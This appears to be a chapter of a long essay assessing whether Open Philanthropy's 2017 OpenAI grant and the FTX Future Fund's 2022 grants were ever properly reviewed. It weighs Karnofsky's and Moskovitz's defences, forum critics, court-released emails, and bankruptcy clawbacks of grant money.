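A private review may still exist. Karnofsky presumably told colleagues what he saw at OpenAI, and staff may have written down their conclusions when the grant ended. There are legitimate reasons to keep such a document private. Directors normally have to keep a company's business confidential, and OpenAI might have told Karnofsky less if it had expected the information to be published. Open Philanthropy could still have published a one-page verdict on its own three questions, or said that it had done a review and could not release it.

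Finding the right person to write the review would have been difficult. Karnofsky knew the most about the partnership, but he would have been assessing his own judgement. His family ties also gave him a reason to think well of OpenAI until the Amodeis left. Afterwards, his wife was helping to run one of its main competitors. If he had praised OpenAI in 2019 or criticised it in 2022, readers would have had good reason to discount his verdict, however honest it was. A colleague without those ties would have been a better judge.

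Karnofsky went on leave in March 2023 and left Open Philanthropy in April 2024. His successors could then have reviewed the grant with less embarrassment, as new loan officers at the Argentine bank did with their predecessors' loans. They do not seem to have done so publicly. The collection of lessons on Open Philanthropy's website in 2025 has nothing about OpenAI, and the page about the grant at Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, still gives only the original terms and reasoning. Karnofsky and Moskovitz have both commented informally on the grant, but neither has worked through the questions that Open Philanthropy set in 2017.

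### What outsiders can answer

OpenAI clearly remained a leading AI research group. ChatGPT set off a worldwide rush into generative AI, and by May 2026 OpenAI was worth $852 billion, according to KTVU's *Live updates* on Musk's lawsuit against the company. Open Philanthropy made an impressive forecast in seeing early that OpenAI might become extraordinarily important, when few philanthropists were paying attention. But OpenAI's importance makes the other two questions matter more, because it increases both the value of influence over OpenAI and any harm done by helping it grow. Open Philanthropy's grant was also substantial. Musk, whom KTVU describes as OpenAI's main early funder, gave $38 million in its first years, only $8 million more than Open Philanthropy.

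It is much harder to establish whether the partnership changed what OpenAI did. During Karnofsky's roughly four and a half years on the board, OpenAI kept its for-profit arm under the nonprofit's control, and by 2019 safety and policy were two of its staff's three main areas of work. He may deserve some of the credit, but Amodei and Christiano, who also cared about safety, were already at OpenAI when Open Philanthropy made the grant. Outsiders can't separate his influence from theirs without board minutes or testimony from other directors.

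Reviewers could disagree about whether Altman's dismissal belongs to the grant's record. Toner, who voted for it, probably owed her seat to Karnofsky, but the funding had ended three years earlier and she was acting for herself. If the dismissal counts, the result was poor by the funder's own standards. The directors had the legal power to remove the chief executive but could not keep him out, and Toner and Tasha McCauley, another outside director who had voted to dismiss him, lost their seats.

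Toner's complaint that Altman kept the board uninformed matters here too, because a director who does not know what a company is doing can do little to change it. But she was defending a decision that had failed, and her account covers the period after Karnofsky left. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that Musk's lawyers also attacked Altman's credibility in the 2026 trial, using testimony from Toner, Sutskever and OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati. The court dismissed Musk's claims that Altman and others had betrayed OpenAI's nonprofit mission. None of this shows what Karnofsky was told between 2017 and 2021, which he could disclose himself, within the limits of confidentiality.

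Outsiders know even less about whether the partnership changed Open Philanthropy's own thinking. Such a change was one of the main benefits Open Philanthropy hoped for, and the one it could most easily have reported without revealing anything about OpenAI.

In 2017 Open Philanthropy described OpenAI's leaders as "highly value-aligned" with itself, though it expected that some disagreements might emerge. Several people who shared its concerns later fell out with those leaders. Jan Leike, who jointly led OpenAI's work on controlling highly capable AI, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Toner and McCauley argued the same month that no AI company could reliably govern itself under pressure to make profits. But these critics were speaking for themselves, and the break was not complete. In 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Christiano, Karnofsky's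 former housemate, to its board and to the committee that oversees safety across the company.

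## Later verdicts on the OpenAI grant

Open Philanthropy never published the review it had promised, so the best evidence of what its leaders think of the OpenAI grant is a podcast interview and a few forum comments. Critics have written more, though few of them saw what happened inside OpenAI. Emails released during Musk's lawsuit now make it possible to check some of both sides' claims.

### Karnofsky's answer

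On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel asked Karnofsky how he thought about grants that might do harm, and gave the OpenAI grant as an example. Karnofsky replied that Open Philanthropy works hard to understand the downsides before a big decision, and especially wants to avoid entering a field on a theory that a little more homework would have shown to be wrong. If the benefits still seem to outweigh the harms, he said, it generally goes ahead and accepts that some grants will have unintended effects.

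He then conceded the critics' main premise that, all else being equal, faster progress in AI is bad because it leaves less time to prepare. But he called the claim that OpenAI had been bad for the world overall "highly debatable". He said OpenAI had done some good things and set important precedents, and he guessed that it cared much more about the risks of advanced AI than the company that would have existed in its place. He also distinguished the grant from OpenAI itself, because much of the grant's purpose was to give Open Philanthropy a part in OpenAI's early decisions.

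His overall rating of the grant is unclear. In the published transcript, he says he doesn't look back on it as "one of the better grants we've made, not one of the worse ones". If the "don't" is a transcription error, he ranked the grant among the better ones. If he said "nor" instead of "not", he put it somewhere in the middle. The first reading fits the rest of the answer better, since he was defending the grant, but the sentence is weak evidence for either.

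The episode came out on 3 January 2023, according to Metacast's *Holden Karnofsky* (2023), but Karnofsky probably recorded it at least two months earlier. In it he names Sam Bankman-Fried, alongside Moskovitz and Tuna, as a billionaire interested in doing as much good as possible, which he would hardly have said after FTX collapsed in November 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of that month. So when Karnofsky defended the grant, OpenAI had probably not yet set off the race that critics now blame it for, and the board's fight with Altman was a year away. He does not appear to have reviewed the question again in public.

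In his answer, he did not say which precedents he meant or name one decision that his presence changed. He also set doing the homework as a standard, but did not say whether Open Philanthropy had met it. Open Philanthropy could have found objections to OpenAI. In January 2016, more than a year before the grant, someone whose name the court redacted warned Musk by email that OpenAI's enthusiasm for openly sharing AI might increase the danger to the world. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection of correspondence released by the court and OpenAI, includes the message. Open Philanthropy's page about the grant did discuss openness, but as a forum commenter complained in 2023, it did not mention that the money might speed up a race.

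Karnofsky has disclosed a financial interest in both OpenAI and Anthropic through his wife. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice and interviewed him on its podcast, told listeners that the marriage gave him conflicts of interest as well as a close view of events. It added that Open Philanthropy was 80,000 Hours' largest funder.

It is unclear which way these interests would push him. Criticising OpenAI might help Anthropic, so his favourable comments about OpenAI went against one of his interests. But his argument about the company that would otherwise have existed is also a common defence of Anthropic, which holds that if someone is going to build powerful AI anyway, it should be people who worry about it. Giving up that argument for OpenAI would therefore make it harder to use in defence of Anthropic.

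### Moskovitz on what would have happened anyway

Moskovitz, whose money paid for the grant, discussed it in a forum thread where someone had asked how Open Philanthropy used its board seat. He was not sure what he could legally share, and said it is difficult to show what any one director changed. But he said Karnofsky had been "holding space for safety and governance concerns" and encouraging OpenAI's other leaders to spend time on them. Another commenter offered hearsay, recalling that Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, had said the seat led to good changes that a nondisclosure agreement prevented her from describing.

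After rereading some messages from 2016 and talking to Karnofsky, Moskovitz put the chance that OpenAI would not have started without the grant at "effectively 0%". He thought OpenAI would most likely have run low on funds sooner, and so created its for-profit arm and raised money from investors before 2019, though its first donors might have given more instead. He hoped that Open Philanthropy's involvement had slowed AI progress, and was "quite skeptical" that it had sped it up.

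He is certainly right that OpenAI would have existed without the grant, since it was already fifteen months old, but few critics claim otherwise. The person arguing with him asked the better question of whether OpenAI would still have achieved enough by 2019 to persuade Microsoft to invest $1 billion.

Moskovitz also recalled Altman's approach to the deal as more like an invitation to join in, with "no worries if not", than an offer to sell a board seat to close a funding gap. The emails are consistent with this. In June 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman suggested to Musk that five people govern the new laboratory: Moskovitz, Bill Gates, Pierre Omidyar, Musk and Altman himself.

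If OpenAI could easily have done without the grant, the money did little harm. But that would also weaken the case that the grant bought influence, because Karnofsky, as a director, could not have threatened much by withholding money that was easy to replace. He would have had to rely on his vote and persuasion.

### How much the money could have mattered

The commenter who pressed Moskovitz thought that research like OpenAI's was messy and that money could partly substitute for luck. If an expensive experiment produces nothing impressive, a laboratory with more money left may be more likely to adjust the settings and try again instead of giving up on the approach.

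The commenter illustrated this with an urn from which each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing a breakthrough. The chance of at least one breakthrough in *n* draws is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. Open Philanthropy's $30 million pays for thirty more draws, and their value depends on how many OpenAI could already afford.

| Money from other sources | Chance of a breakthrough without the grant | Chance with the grant |
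|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 26% |
| $100 million | 63% | 73% |
| $1 billion | 99.996% | 99.997% |

Moskovitz preferred something like the last row. He pointed out that OpenAI's original backers had announced up to $1 billion in grants, and he thought OpenAI should have been able to draw on that money if needed. But most of it never came. In response to Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI (2024) said the nonprofit had received less than $45 million from him and more than $90 million from everyone else. According to federal tax filings, donations through 2021 totaled $133.2 million, most of it given before the for-profit arm opened in 2019.

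Without Open Philanthropy's $30 million, about $103 million remains, which puts OpenAI in the middle row. If only two of the three yearly payments had arrived by the time OpenAI turned to investors, the grant raised the chance from 63% to 70%.

The grant was also large relative to OpenAI's yearly budget, and the lab does not appear to have had a billion dollars in reserve. OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, about a quarter of its expenses, which implies a total of around $32 million. Open Philanthropy was paying the equivalent of almost a third of that. In July 2017 Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research, wanted to go from 600 graphics processors to 5,000 as soon as possible, at a cost of up to $18 million over the following year. The month before, he had told Musk that 95% of progress came from being able to run big experiments quickly. In September Musk stopped giving,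 and Reid Hoffman, another early backer, had to cover salaries and running costs.

The commenter chose the 1% in the urn illustration arbitrarily, but it is nearly the least favorable figure for Open Philanthropy. With $100 million from elsewhere, thirty more draws add the most to the chance of a breakthrough when each has a 0.9% chance of success, and even then they add less than 10 percentage points. If the chance per draw is 0.1%, they add about 3 points, because a breakthrough remains unlikely either way. If it is 5%, they add half a point, because OpenAI would almost certainly have had a breakthrough without them. So if research works roughly like this, the grant cannot have made a very large difference to OpenAI's chances. But Sutskever seems to have thought that the size of a single experiment mattered far more than the number of attempts. In that case, an extra $10 million a year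 could have made more difference than in the urn example, or none at all.

The calculation also assumes that nobody would have replaced the grant. Moskovitz thought somebody would have. He had been a director of Vicarious, which did only research for most of its life, and he said that raising money there took an investor who got excited about the story, plus some smaller milestones along the way. OpenAI could have survived the loss of $30 million without a spectacular model, as long as someone was willing to put in that much on whatever terms it could get.

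The emails give him some support. Greg Brockman, another of OpenAI's founders, told Musk in January 2018 that potential backers had some appetite for donating and a "very large appetite" for investing. OpenAI could also show them that its software had beaten the world's best players at a one-against-one version of the video game Dota 2 in August 2017. Sutskever had predicted in June that this was a month away, so a grant announced in March probably contributed little to it. Hoffman's rescue suggests that other donors would give when money ran short. If they had replaced half of Open Philanthropy's $30 million, the grant's effect in the urn example would fall from about 10 points to about 5.

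There is less support for the idea that the grant slowed OpenAI down. Moskovitz reasoned that more donated money meant a longer wait before OpenAI needed investors. But according to a timeline that OpenAI (2024) published later in the dispute with Musk, its leaders had concluded by early 2017 that they would need billions of dollars. That summer they and Musk agreed that a for-profit was the next step. The plan collapsed in September because they could not agree on who would control it. OpenAI was ready to turn to investors within months of receiving the grant, so it is hard to see how the extra money could have held it back.

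The grant probably made OpenAI slightly more likely to succeed and may have slightly sped up its progress. Moskovitz was right to reject the claim that the grant created the company, but he underestimated how much OpenAI needed the money in 2017.

### Karnofsky and the for-profit plan

One email is directly relevant to whether Open Philanthropy gained any influence. On 22 September 2017, Shivon Zilis, a go-between for Musk and OpenAI, sent Musk a summary of a conversation with Altman. She wrote that, according to Altman, "Holden was irked by the move to for-profit". Karnofsky had potentially offered more money if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit, but had not firmly committed. Altman "threw out a $100M figure".

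The email is a second-hand account of what Karnofsky said, written for a third person, and the figure may have been Altman's own guess. If Karnofsky had anything like that amount in mind, it was two and a half times what Open Philanthropy spent on AI in all of 2017. Either way, the email is the best public evidence that he used his position to argue for something specific. The partnership also kept him informed, at least in this case, because he knew about the plan a year and a half before OpenAI announced a for-profit arm.

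It is unclear whether he changed anything. OpenAI remained a nonprofit for the time being mainly because the negotiations with Musk had failed. Two days before Zilis wrote, Musk had told the founders to either do something on their own or continue as a nonprofit, and had said he would stop funding them until they committed to staying.

Another $100 million from Open Philanthropy would probably not have kept OpenAI a nonprofit for long. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* says that Brockman and Sutskever preferred a for-profit but were open to staying a nonprofit if it could raise enough money. A few weeks earlier, Zilis had reported that they thought the data centre they needed would cost $100 million by itself.

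Karnofsky objected in 2017, so a reviewer would want to know whether he supported the for-profit arm that OpenAI created in 2019. The answer would help greatly in judging how valuable his board seat was.

### Harm that does not depend on the money

Many critics think the $30 million was the least important part of the grant. By taking a seat on OpenAI's board, Open Philanthropy signalled to people who trusted its judgement that OpenAI was a respectable place to work. Open Philanthropy was especially influential among effective altruists, who try to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. Many of the people worried about AI were effective altruists.

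A commenter in the 2023 forum thread about funding AI laboratories thought the resulting labour mattered far more than the cash, and guessed that people with such motives had brought advanced AI forward by six months to three years by working at OpenAI. The commenter acknowledged that most people would give a lower figure, and added that most of these employees were not there because of the grant. If the grant accounted for 1% of the effect, it brought advanced AI forward by between two and eleven days. Nobody knows whether 1% is close to the right share, but some of the most important recruits, including Amodei and Christiano, had joined before the grant.

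The same commenter nevertheless thought the OpenAI grant was quite likely the best Open Philanthropy had made, because it bought very valuable influence over OpenAI for little money. Someone who accepted the speed-up estimate replied that it made the grant look even worse.

Another charge is that the grant kept critics quiet. One forum writer argued that OpenAI had traded a board seat for money and, more importantly, for an endorsement. The writer thought this headed off what might have become loud opposition from one of the few communities that considered it reckless to build the kind of AI OpenAI was pursuing. In the writer's account, many members of that community had private doubts about OpenAI but said little in public and went to work there, and OpenAI no longer needed their approval once it was rich and famous.

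OpenAI's leaders did value that kind of approval. In the January 2018 email, Brockman told Musk that "our biggest tool is the moral high ground", and that to keep it OpenAI would have to do more work on safety and try to remain a nonprofit. But he did not mention Open Philanthropy, and the email does not show that OpenAI accepted the grant to win over critics. Another forum user thought the theory made Altman out to be uniquely scheming, and the person who proposed it was not confident in it either.

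The charge is plausible, because people do hesitate to attack an organisation that their main funder has joined, but criticism that people did not voice is difficult to measure. As far as we know, no contract barred Karnofsky from criticising OpenAI. When someone raised OpenAI's nondisparagement agreements with him in 2022, he wrote that he had not signed one and did not know whether OpenAI used them. Critics later replied that, as a former director, he could have asked, and that he could have invited worried employees to contact him.

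These harms are probably larger than any effect of the money, but they are harder to attribute to this grant, since OpenAI would have attracted idealistic researchers without it.

### Whether the mistake was losing the seat

Some people think Open Philanthropy was right to buy a seat on OpenAI's board but should not have let it go. One commenter found $30 million a reasonable price for a seat at what became the leading AI company, particularly because its nonprofit directors could overrule the business. In this view, nobody fought hard enough to keep the seat when Karnofsky had to leave because of his wife's role at Anthropic. The commenter counted about half the board members as sympathetic to AI safety at the start of 2023 and none a year later.

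Open Philanthropy's seat on OpenAI's board may always have been temporary, since Karnofsky told Patel that the grant had bought it "for a few years". After 2019 OpenAI had Microsoft's money, and another $10 million a year would have given Open Philanthropy little extra influence. Toner was a good choice to succeed Karnofsky if the aim was to have a director who understood the risks.

The directors who dismissed Altman in November 2023 already had enough votes. They lost because the staff threatened to leave, and one more friendly vote on the board would not have prevented that. A director loyal to Open Philanthropy might have suggested better timing or prepared employees for the decision, but this is speculation.

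Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety research group Redwood Research, made a stronger argument for the grant. For a while after Altman's dismissal, prediction market prices implied that he might well stay out. If he had, critics would not now call the grant's effect on OpenAI's governance underwhelming, so they should not act as if that result was obvious in 2017.

Opinions in the 2023 thread changed with the news. When OpenAI promised that year to spend 20% of its computing power on alignment over four years, one commenter wrote that the grant seemed to have succeeded. Another pointed out that the promise covered only the computing power OpenAI had already secured, while the amount used in training was growing about 4.2-fold a year. At that rate, 20% of the 2023 level would be less than 0.1% of the 2027 level. On 18 November, the day after the directors dismissed Altman, a commenter wrote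 that the grant still looked like a good bet, but worried that Altman might return and remove the safety-minded directors, which is more or less what happened.

Those commenters were reacting to the latest result, much as Baron and Hershey's students reacted to whether the patient lived. None of them had learned anything new about the 2017 decision.

### Fowler's demand for an outside review

In 2024 Stephen Fowler posted the harshest verdict. He argued that OpenAI was plainly putting capability ahead of safety, and that Open Philanthropy should have expected this because organisations rarely turn down great wealth and power. He also argued that decision-makers who suffer no consequences have no reason to be careful. He concluded that everyone involved in the grant "shouldn't be allowed anywhere near AI Safety decision making in the future". He named Karnofsky and Christiano, and wanted objective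 outsiders to re-examine potentially every major decision they had played a part in.

Shlegeris replied that Open Philanthropy had not made the grant to help OpenAI go faster, and that showing OpenAI was bad was not enough to show the grant was bad. He argued that Fowler could justify his conclusion only by showing that the decision was obviously wrong at the time.

Fowler also thought the grant had achieved little influence, made OpenAI look safer than it was, encouraged people to work there, and given money directly to an organisation trying to build the dangerous technology. He acknowledged that he had no inside knowledge of Open Philanthropy and might have misread its page when he accused it of taking open publication of powerful AI too seriously. He found the argument from the markets slightly persuasive, but pointed out that Open Philanthropy knew far more about OpenAI than the average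 person betting on its future.

Fowler was right that incentives mattered, and this could have been foreseen. One commenter claimed to have argued publicly since 2018, a year after the grant, that trying to influence AI companies from inside would fail because of their incentives, and that the conflicts of interest would do damage. Another participant sensibly replied that if failure had been obvious, somebody should have said so at the time, and those people would be the ones to trust now. OpenAI was also a nonprofit when it received the money, which made the prediction harder than Fowler implied. The grant does not look obviously foolish by the standards of 2017, but it was also reasonable then to think that one director would struggle to restrain a company once it needed billions.

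Much of the argument was about blame. One participant thought Fowler was scapegoating people, and recommended a blameless postmortem, a written inquiry that looks for the causes of a failure without accusing anyone of bad faith or incompetence. The investigator assumes that everyone meant well and acted sensibly on what they knew, then asks why they lacked the right information. The participant quoted guidance on the method: "You can't 'fix' people, but you can fix systems and processes". The practice began in medicine and aviation, where mistakes can be fatal, and Google's engineers adopted it for outages.

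The case for reviewing the OpenAI grant without setting out to assign blame is partly practical. Karnofsky and his colleagues have most of the evidence, so an inquiry needs their help, and they will be more forthcoming if its findings won't end their careers. An inquirer who starts out convinced that they behaved badly might also fail to notice evidence that they didn't.

A critic answered that the comparison with Google does not work, because Google's managers can order an inquiry, question the staff and change the system. Nobody in the forum could make Karnofsky or Christiano do anything, and it was unclear to whom they were accountable. The critic added that donors and colleagues need to know whose judgement has been poor, and that a rule against blaming people hides this from them. The participant who had proposed the postmortem agreed that the lack of accountability mattered, and said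 a demand for an investigation or an apology would have been more reasonable than a ban.

Loan officers at the Argentine bank hid bad news to protect their careers, which suggests that a blameless inquiry could help. Moskovitz and Tuna could commission one, because it was their money, and so could Coefficient Giving's current leaders. The inquiry could establish what Karnofsky argued for on the board and what OpenAI's other leaders did in response. Whoever commissioned it would need to decide separately whether to trust the same people with the next large grant, because that requires judging individuals.

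Fowler's demand for removals would probably make the next review worse. Another commenter pointed out that it is easy to punish a leader whose bold grant fails, but overlooking a great opportunity usually goes unnoticed. If visible failures end careers, funders will make safe grants and miss more opportunities. The commenter suggested treating wasted money leniently and punishing only grants that were clearly likely at the time to do serious harm. That seems about right, but deciding whether the OpenAI grant was one of those would require an inquiry that has not happened.

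Fowler also wanted the reviewers to be objective, and someone asked who they would be. People who opposed the grant from the start also have reputations to defend, and many others in the field have been funded by Open Philanthropy or hope to be. A retired judge or an accident investigator would have no such stake, but would need months to learn the subject.

### Self-justification or fair judgement

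Parts of Karnofsky's answer look like self-justification. When asked about harm, he cited OpenAI's good deeds, then said a worse company might have taken its place, and then turned to the grant's separate purpose. He gave no details that a listener could check.

But people with no part in the decision have said much the same. Shlegeris also insisted on judging the grant separately from OpenAI, and he was right to. A disinterested reviewer would also have to consider what might have existed in OpenAI's place. She could well share Karnofsky's doubt that OpenAI was bad for the world, at least on the evidence of 2022. Unlike him, she would then list the benefits, estimate the speed-up, and say what evidence would change her mind.

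Moskovitz did some of this. He consulted old messages, proposed specific alternatives, gave a probability, and argued the details with a stranger. He presented the idea that the grant had slowed things down as a hope. An obvious weakness of his method was that he relied on his own organisation's messages and on the man whose work he was judging. His main errors also favoured him. He treated the billion dollars OpenAI had announced as available money, and he thought the grant had probably postponed the for-profit arm when OpenAI was already planning one. An outsider might have made the first mistake too, since the press had widely repeated the figure. The second was harder for anyone to spot before the emails came out.

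The email about Karnofsky's objection to the for-profit plan, however, is the most useful public evidence for anyone defending the grant, and neither he nor Moskovitz mentioned it. People concerned only with their reputations would have been tempted to mention it. Karnofsky probably kept quiet because he felt bound by confidentiality, which makes it a little more believable that the grant had other benefits he could not describe. There may also have been failures he could not describe, and readers cannot weigh them against the benefits.

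Karnofsky, Moskovitz and Coefficient Giving do not appear to have published any new assessment of the grant in 2025 or 2026, although Musk's lawsuit gave them an occasion to do so. While the suit was under way, one forum user asked why Open Philanthropy had not filed a brief or commented, given that OpenAI was trying to escape the control of the nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had funded. Another replied that its staff might be called as witnesses about what OpenAI had promised donors, which would be a good reason to say nothing. The written grant agreement might also have left Open Philanthropy with no legal claim of its own. This was guesswork, but it is a plausible explanation and a more innocent one than embarrassment. It is weaker now that the court has dismissed Musk's claims, unless an appeal revives the case.

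## The FTX Future Fund, whose grants were never fully reviewed

Musk's lawsuit may have given Open Philanthropy a legal reason to keep quiet about OpenAI, but people connected with the FTX Future Fund had much stronger legal reasons to keep quiet. The fund opened in late February 2022, mostly with Bankman-Fried's money, and aimed to spend between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year, according to Reuters' *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (2023). Less than nine months later, FTX was bankrupt and the fund's team had resigned.

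Nick Beckstead, who had come from Open Philanthropy, ran the fund. His team appears to have published only one review of its own work, the *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead et al., 2022), four months after the fund launched.

### What the fund tried

The team's main aim for 2022 was to test ways of giving away very large sums. One was regranting, in which the fund gave more than 100 people budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars. It set aside over $100 million for a trial lasting until the autumn. The fund checked the regrantors' proposals, usually within 72 hours, for possible harm, conflicts of interest and effects on the effective altruism community, but otherwise mostly deferred to them.

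The other was an open call. For three weeks from 28 February anyone could apply, and the fund accepted 69 of more than 1,700 applications. Staff also made 25 grants and investments outside both programmes. By mid-June the fund's record looked like this:

| Method | Grants and investments | Total | Average | In AI | Value in AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting | 168 | $31 million | $185,000 | 60 | $11 million |
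| Open call | 69 | $26 million | $380,000 | 15 | $5 million |
| Chosen by staff | 25 | $73 million | $2.9 million | 1 | $5 million |
| All | 262 | $132 million | $504,000 | 76 | $20 million |

The fund rounded its figures, so the rows don't add up exactly. AI received about 15% of the money. Regrantors put roughly a third of their money into AI and staff put in only 7% of theirs, so most of the AI funding came from regrantors. The fund kept the regrantors' names secret, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge how well they chose or whether they favoured their friends.

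The largest AI regrant the fund described was $5 million for Ought, which was building a research assistant called Elicit on top of a language model. Ought hoped people could supervise AI better by checking the steps of its work. Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell University, got $1.5 million through the open call to work with students and collaborators on alignment theory.

Many of the other AI grants paid for training or early research. One offered up to $490,000 for a nine-week summer course to teach machine learning safety to as many as 100 students. Another offered up to $250,000 to AI Impacts, a research group, to repeat its 2016 survey of when AI experts expected machines to outperform people. More than twenty university students received between $3,000 and $20,000 each for summer projects, mostly on AI safety.

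### What the team thought after four months

Beckstead and colleagues listed the outcomes they had hoped for from each programme and said whether the results were better or worse than expected. The open call did badly. They had wanted it to attract founders from outside effective altruism, but most of the applications that interested them came from people who were already in the movement or working on the fund's priorities. It also took about twice as long as they had hoped, and much of that time went to debating borderline cases. Their published percentages imply that roughly 390 applications got a 4 or 5 out of 10 from their first reviewer, and that only a handful of those were funded.

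The Future Fund's team were much happier with regranting. They thought they would otherwise have missed most of the opportunities it funded, and the programme used less than half as much staff time per dollar. But more than half of the regrantors had not made any grants.

This review was fairly candid. The team called a whole programme a disappointment and therefore had no plans to repeat the open call in the next few months. It did not name any bad grants, but few grants had had time to fail.

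The Future Fund's evidence was weaker than its verdicts suggest. The team did not say whether it had written down its expectations beforehand, so readers cannot check what "better than expected" meant. To show that regrantors weren't wasting money, the team estimated that it would probably have been happy to make about 80% of the regrants, by value, on its own judgment. That figure measures how far the regrantors agreed with the fund, so if the fund's judgment was poor, a high figure would be a bad sign about the regrants.

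A forum commenter also questioned whether the open call was a good experiment, because three weeks is very little time for someone with a full-time job and no connection to effective altruism to plan a new organisation. The lack of such applicants was therefore weak evidence that such people didn't exist.

The best evidence of counterfactual impact came from a biosecurity grant. A regrantor had read a paper by Braden Leach, a law student, and offered to fund him to work on biosecurity policy. Leach had a job offer from a law firm, and the offer was about to expire. The fund approved the grant within 24 hours, and he turned the firm down. Reviewers can rarely see so clearly what a grantee would have done without the grant, but someone would still have to assess the quality of his policy work.

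The team's lists of outcomes covered whether regrantors would waste money, cause harm or quarrel. They included nothing about the donor, such as whether the money would still be available in the autumn.

### The review that should have followed

The team planned to examine the regranting programme and the quality of its grants more systematically once the trial ended in October. It was also working on a standard way to estimate the cost-effectiveness of its grants.

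Parker Whitfill, another forum commenter, went further and suggested that the fund score applications, pay for those above a certain score, and a few years later compare projects just above the line with projects just below it. The two groups should have been about equally promising, so a large difference in what they achieved would probably be due to the money. He also suggested deciding some grants partly at random.

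These are good ideas, but hits-based giving makes them hard to use. Suppose the fund compared thirty projects just above the funding cutoff with thirty just below, and funding doubled a project's chance of a notable success from 5% to 10%. It would expect three successes among the funded projects and one or two among the others, a difference that could easily be luck. The method would work better for common outcomes, such as whether a student was still doing AI safety research three years later.

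FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, weeks after the trial was due to end. The team does not appear to have published the review, and after the resignations nobody was left at the fund to write one.

### Paid, promised and reclaimed

Five people signed the resignation statement, *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned*: Beckstead, Leopold Aschenbrenner, Avital Balwit, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Will MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism and was an unpaid adviser to the fund. They said they had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the businesses behind the fund, and that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments.

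Some grantees never received the money they had been promised, which totaled about $90 million according to an anonymous source quoted in Bloomberg News' *Sam Bankman-Fried's Red Flags Were Seen in All Corners of His Empire*. Korbinian Kettnaker, a PhD student in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge, told Reuters that he had to drop out when his funding fell through.

Grantees who had already received their money could be asked to return it. American bankruptcy law lets a bankrupt company's estate, which collects money for its creditors, demand the return of certain payments made before the collapse. This is called a clawback. A donation is vulnerable because the company got nothing of comparable value for it, even if the recipient did nothing wrong. One nonprofit told Bloomberg News that a $25,000 grant from the Future Fund had come from North Dimension, one of the bankrupt FTX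 companies, and that it had already spent the money.

By 2024 the estate had a list of more than 1,200 charitable donations by FTX companies, not all of them from the Future Fund, and it pursued the largest first. A court-appointed examiner found that it had recovered about $70 million from over 50 nonprofits without suing, according to *FTX Examiner Report*, a forum post by Open Philanthropy's lawyers. The American arm of Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several effective altruist projects, agreed to return all $22.5 million it had received from FTX in 2022, according to *Habryka's quick takes*.

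Some AI safety groups gave the money back or said they would. The Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded after leaving OpenAI, had received $1.25 million. It said the money "morally (if not legally)" belonged to FTX's customers or creditors and that it intended to return all of it, according to a copy of its statement on Longterm Wiki. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which supports university researchers, announced that it had returned all its FTX funds in a settlement.

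A reviewer would have to treat grants that were spent differently from grants that were returned. She can ask what a grant achieved if the group spent it. If the group returned the money, the fund may have paid for no work, or another donor may have paid for the same work.

The unpaid grants could even help her, because they passed the same selection as the paid ones. If most of the unpaid projects went ahead anyway, the fund's money probably made less difference than its staff had thought, and if most folded, as Kettnaker's PhD did, it probably made more. The comparison would be rough, because other donors may have rescued the most promising projects, and the groups that had been paid had to deal with lawyers. But it would avoid the usual problem that rejected applicants tend to be weaker than successful ones.

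### Lightcone and the Center for AI Safety

Lightcone Infrastructure runs LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the discussion of AI safety, and Lighthaven, a conference venue in Berkeley. In 2022 it was legally part of the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which received Lightcone's FTX money. According to court filings reported in Protos' *FTX chasing $5M spent on ‘right-wing’ conference venue*, CFAR received a $2 million grant in March 2022 and another fourteen transfers totaling $2.9 million by October. The filings also describe a $1 million deposit on the hotel that became Lighthaven. FTX said the deposit was an unpaid loan.

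On 13 May 2024, the estate sued CFAR, Lightcone and the company that owns the hotel, according to the PacerMonitor docket *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024). It wanted roughly $5 million back, according to Lever's *FTX Wants Calif. Org To Return $5M In Donations* (2024). It accused CFAR of ignoring its messages for months. But Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, said Lightcone had received about $4 million and had spent almost all of it on the work FTX wanted to support. He also said the estate had rejected a settlement offer without making a counter-offer.

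They settled later that year. Lightcone paid $1.7 million, which Habryka called about half of what it had received from the fund, and spent another 15% on legal fees. The settlement was closer to 35% of the $4.9 million in the filings. In the fundraising post *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, he wrote that the $1.7 million came from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds AI safety work, and a charity linked to him. In return, Tallinn expected to halve his future donations to Lightcone until he had held back $1.29 million.

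Tallinn and Lightcone therefore ended up paying for work that the Future Fund had chosen. Any calculation of the grant's cost-effectiveness should include the legal fees and the time Habryka lost, although the fund's staff could not reasonably have estimated these in early 2022. Habryka wrote that he had spent most of his energy in the previous year on the legal defence and the difficulties of being sued.

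The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, received $6.5 million from FTX between May and September 2022, equal to about a third of the total value of the AI grants the Future Fund had reported by June. In a court filing on 25 October 2023, the estate complained that the center had refused to account voluntarily for the money. PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried’s Payment to AI Nonprofit* (2023) reports that a phone call in August and emails in early October had not resolved this, and that the center had not replied to a formal request on 10 October.

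Five months before that filing, the center published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Several AI executives signed it. A reviewer looking for successes among the groups FTX funded would probably start with that statement, and would want to know how much of the $6.5 million the center had kept and whether the money had paid for the staff who organised the statement. The estate was asking similar questions, so the center had good reason not to answer them in public.

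### What later evidence says about the AI grants

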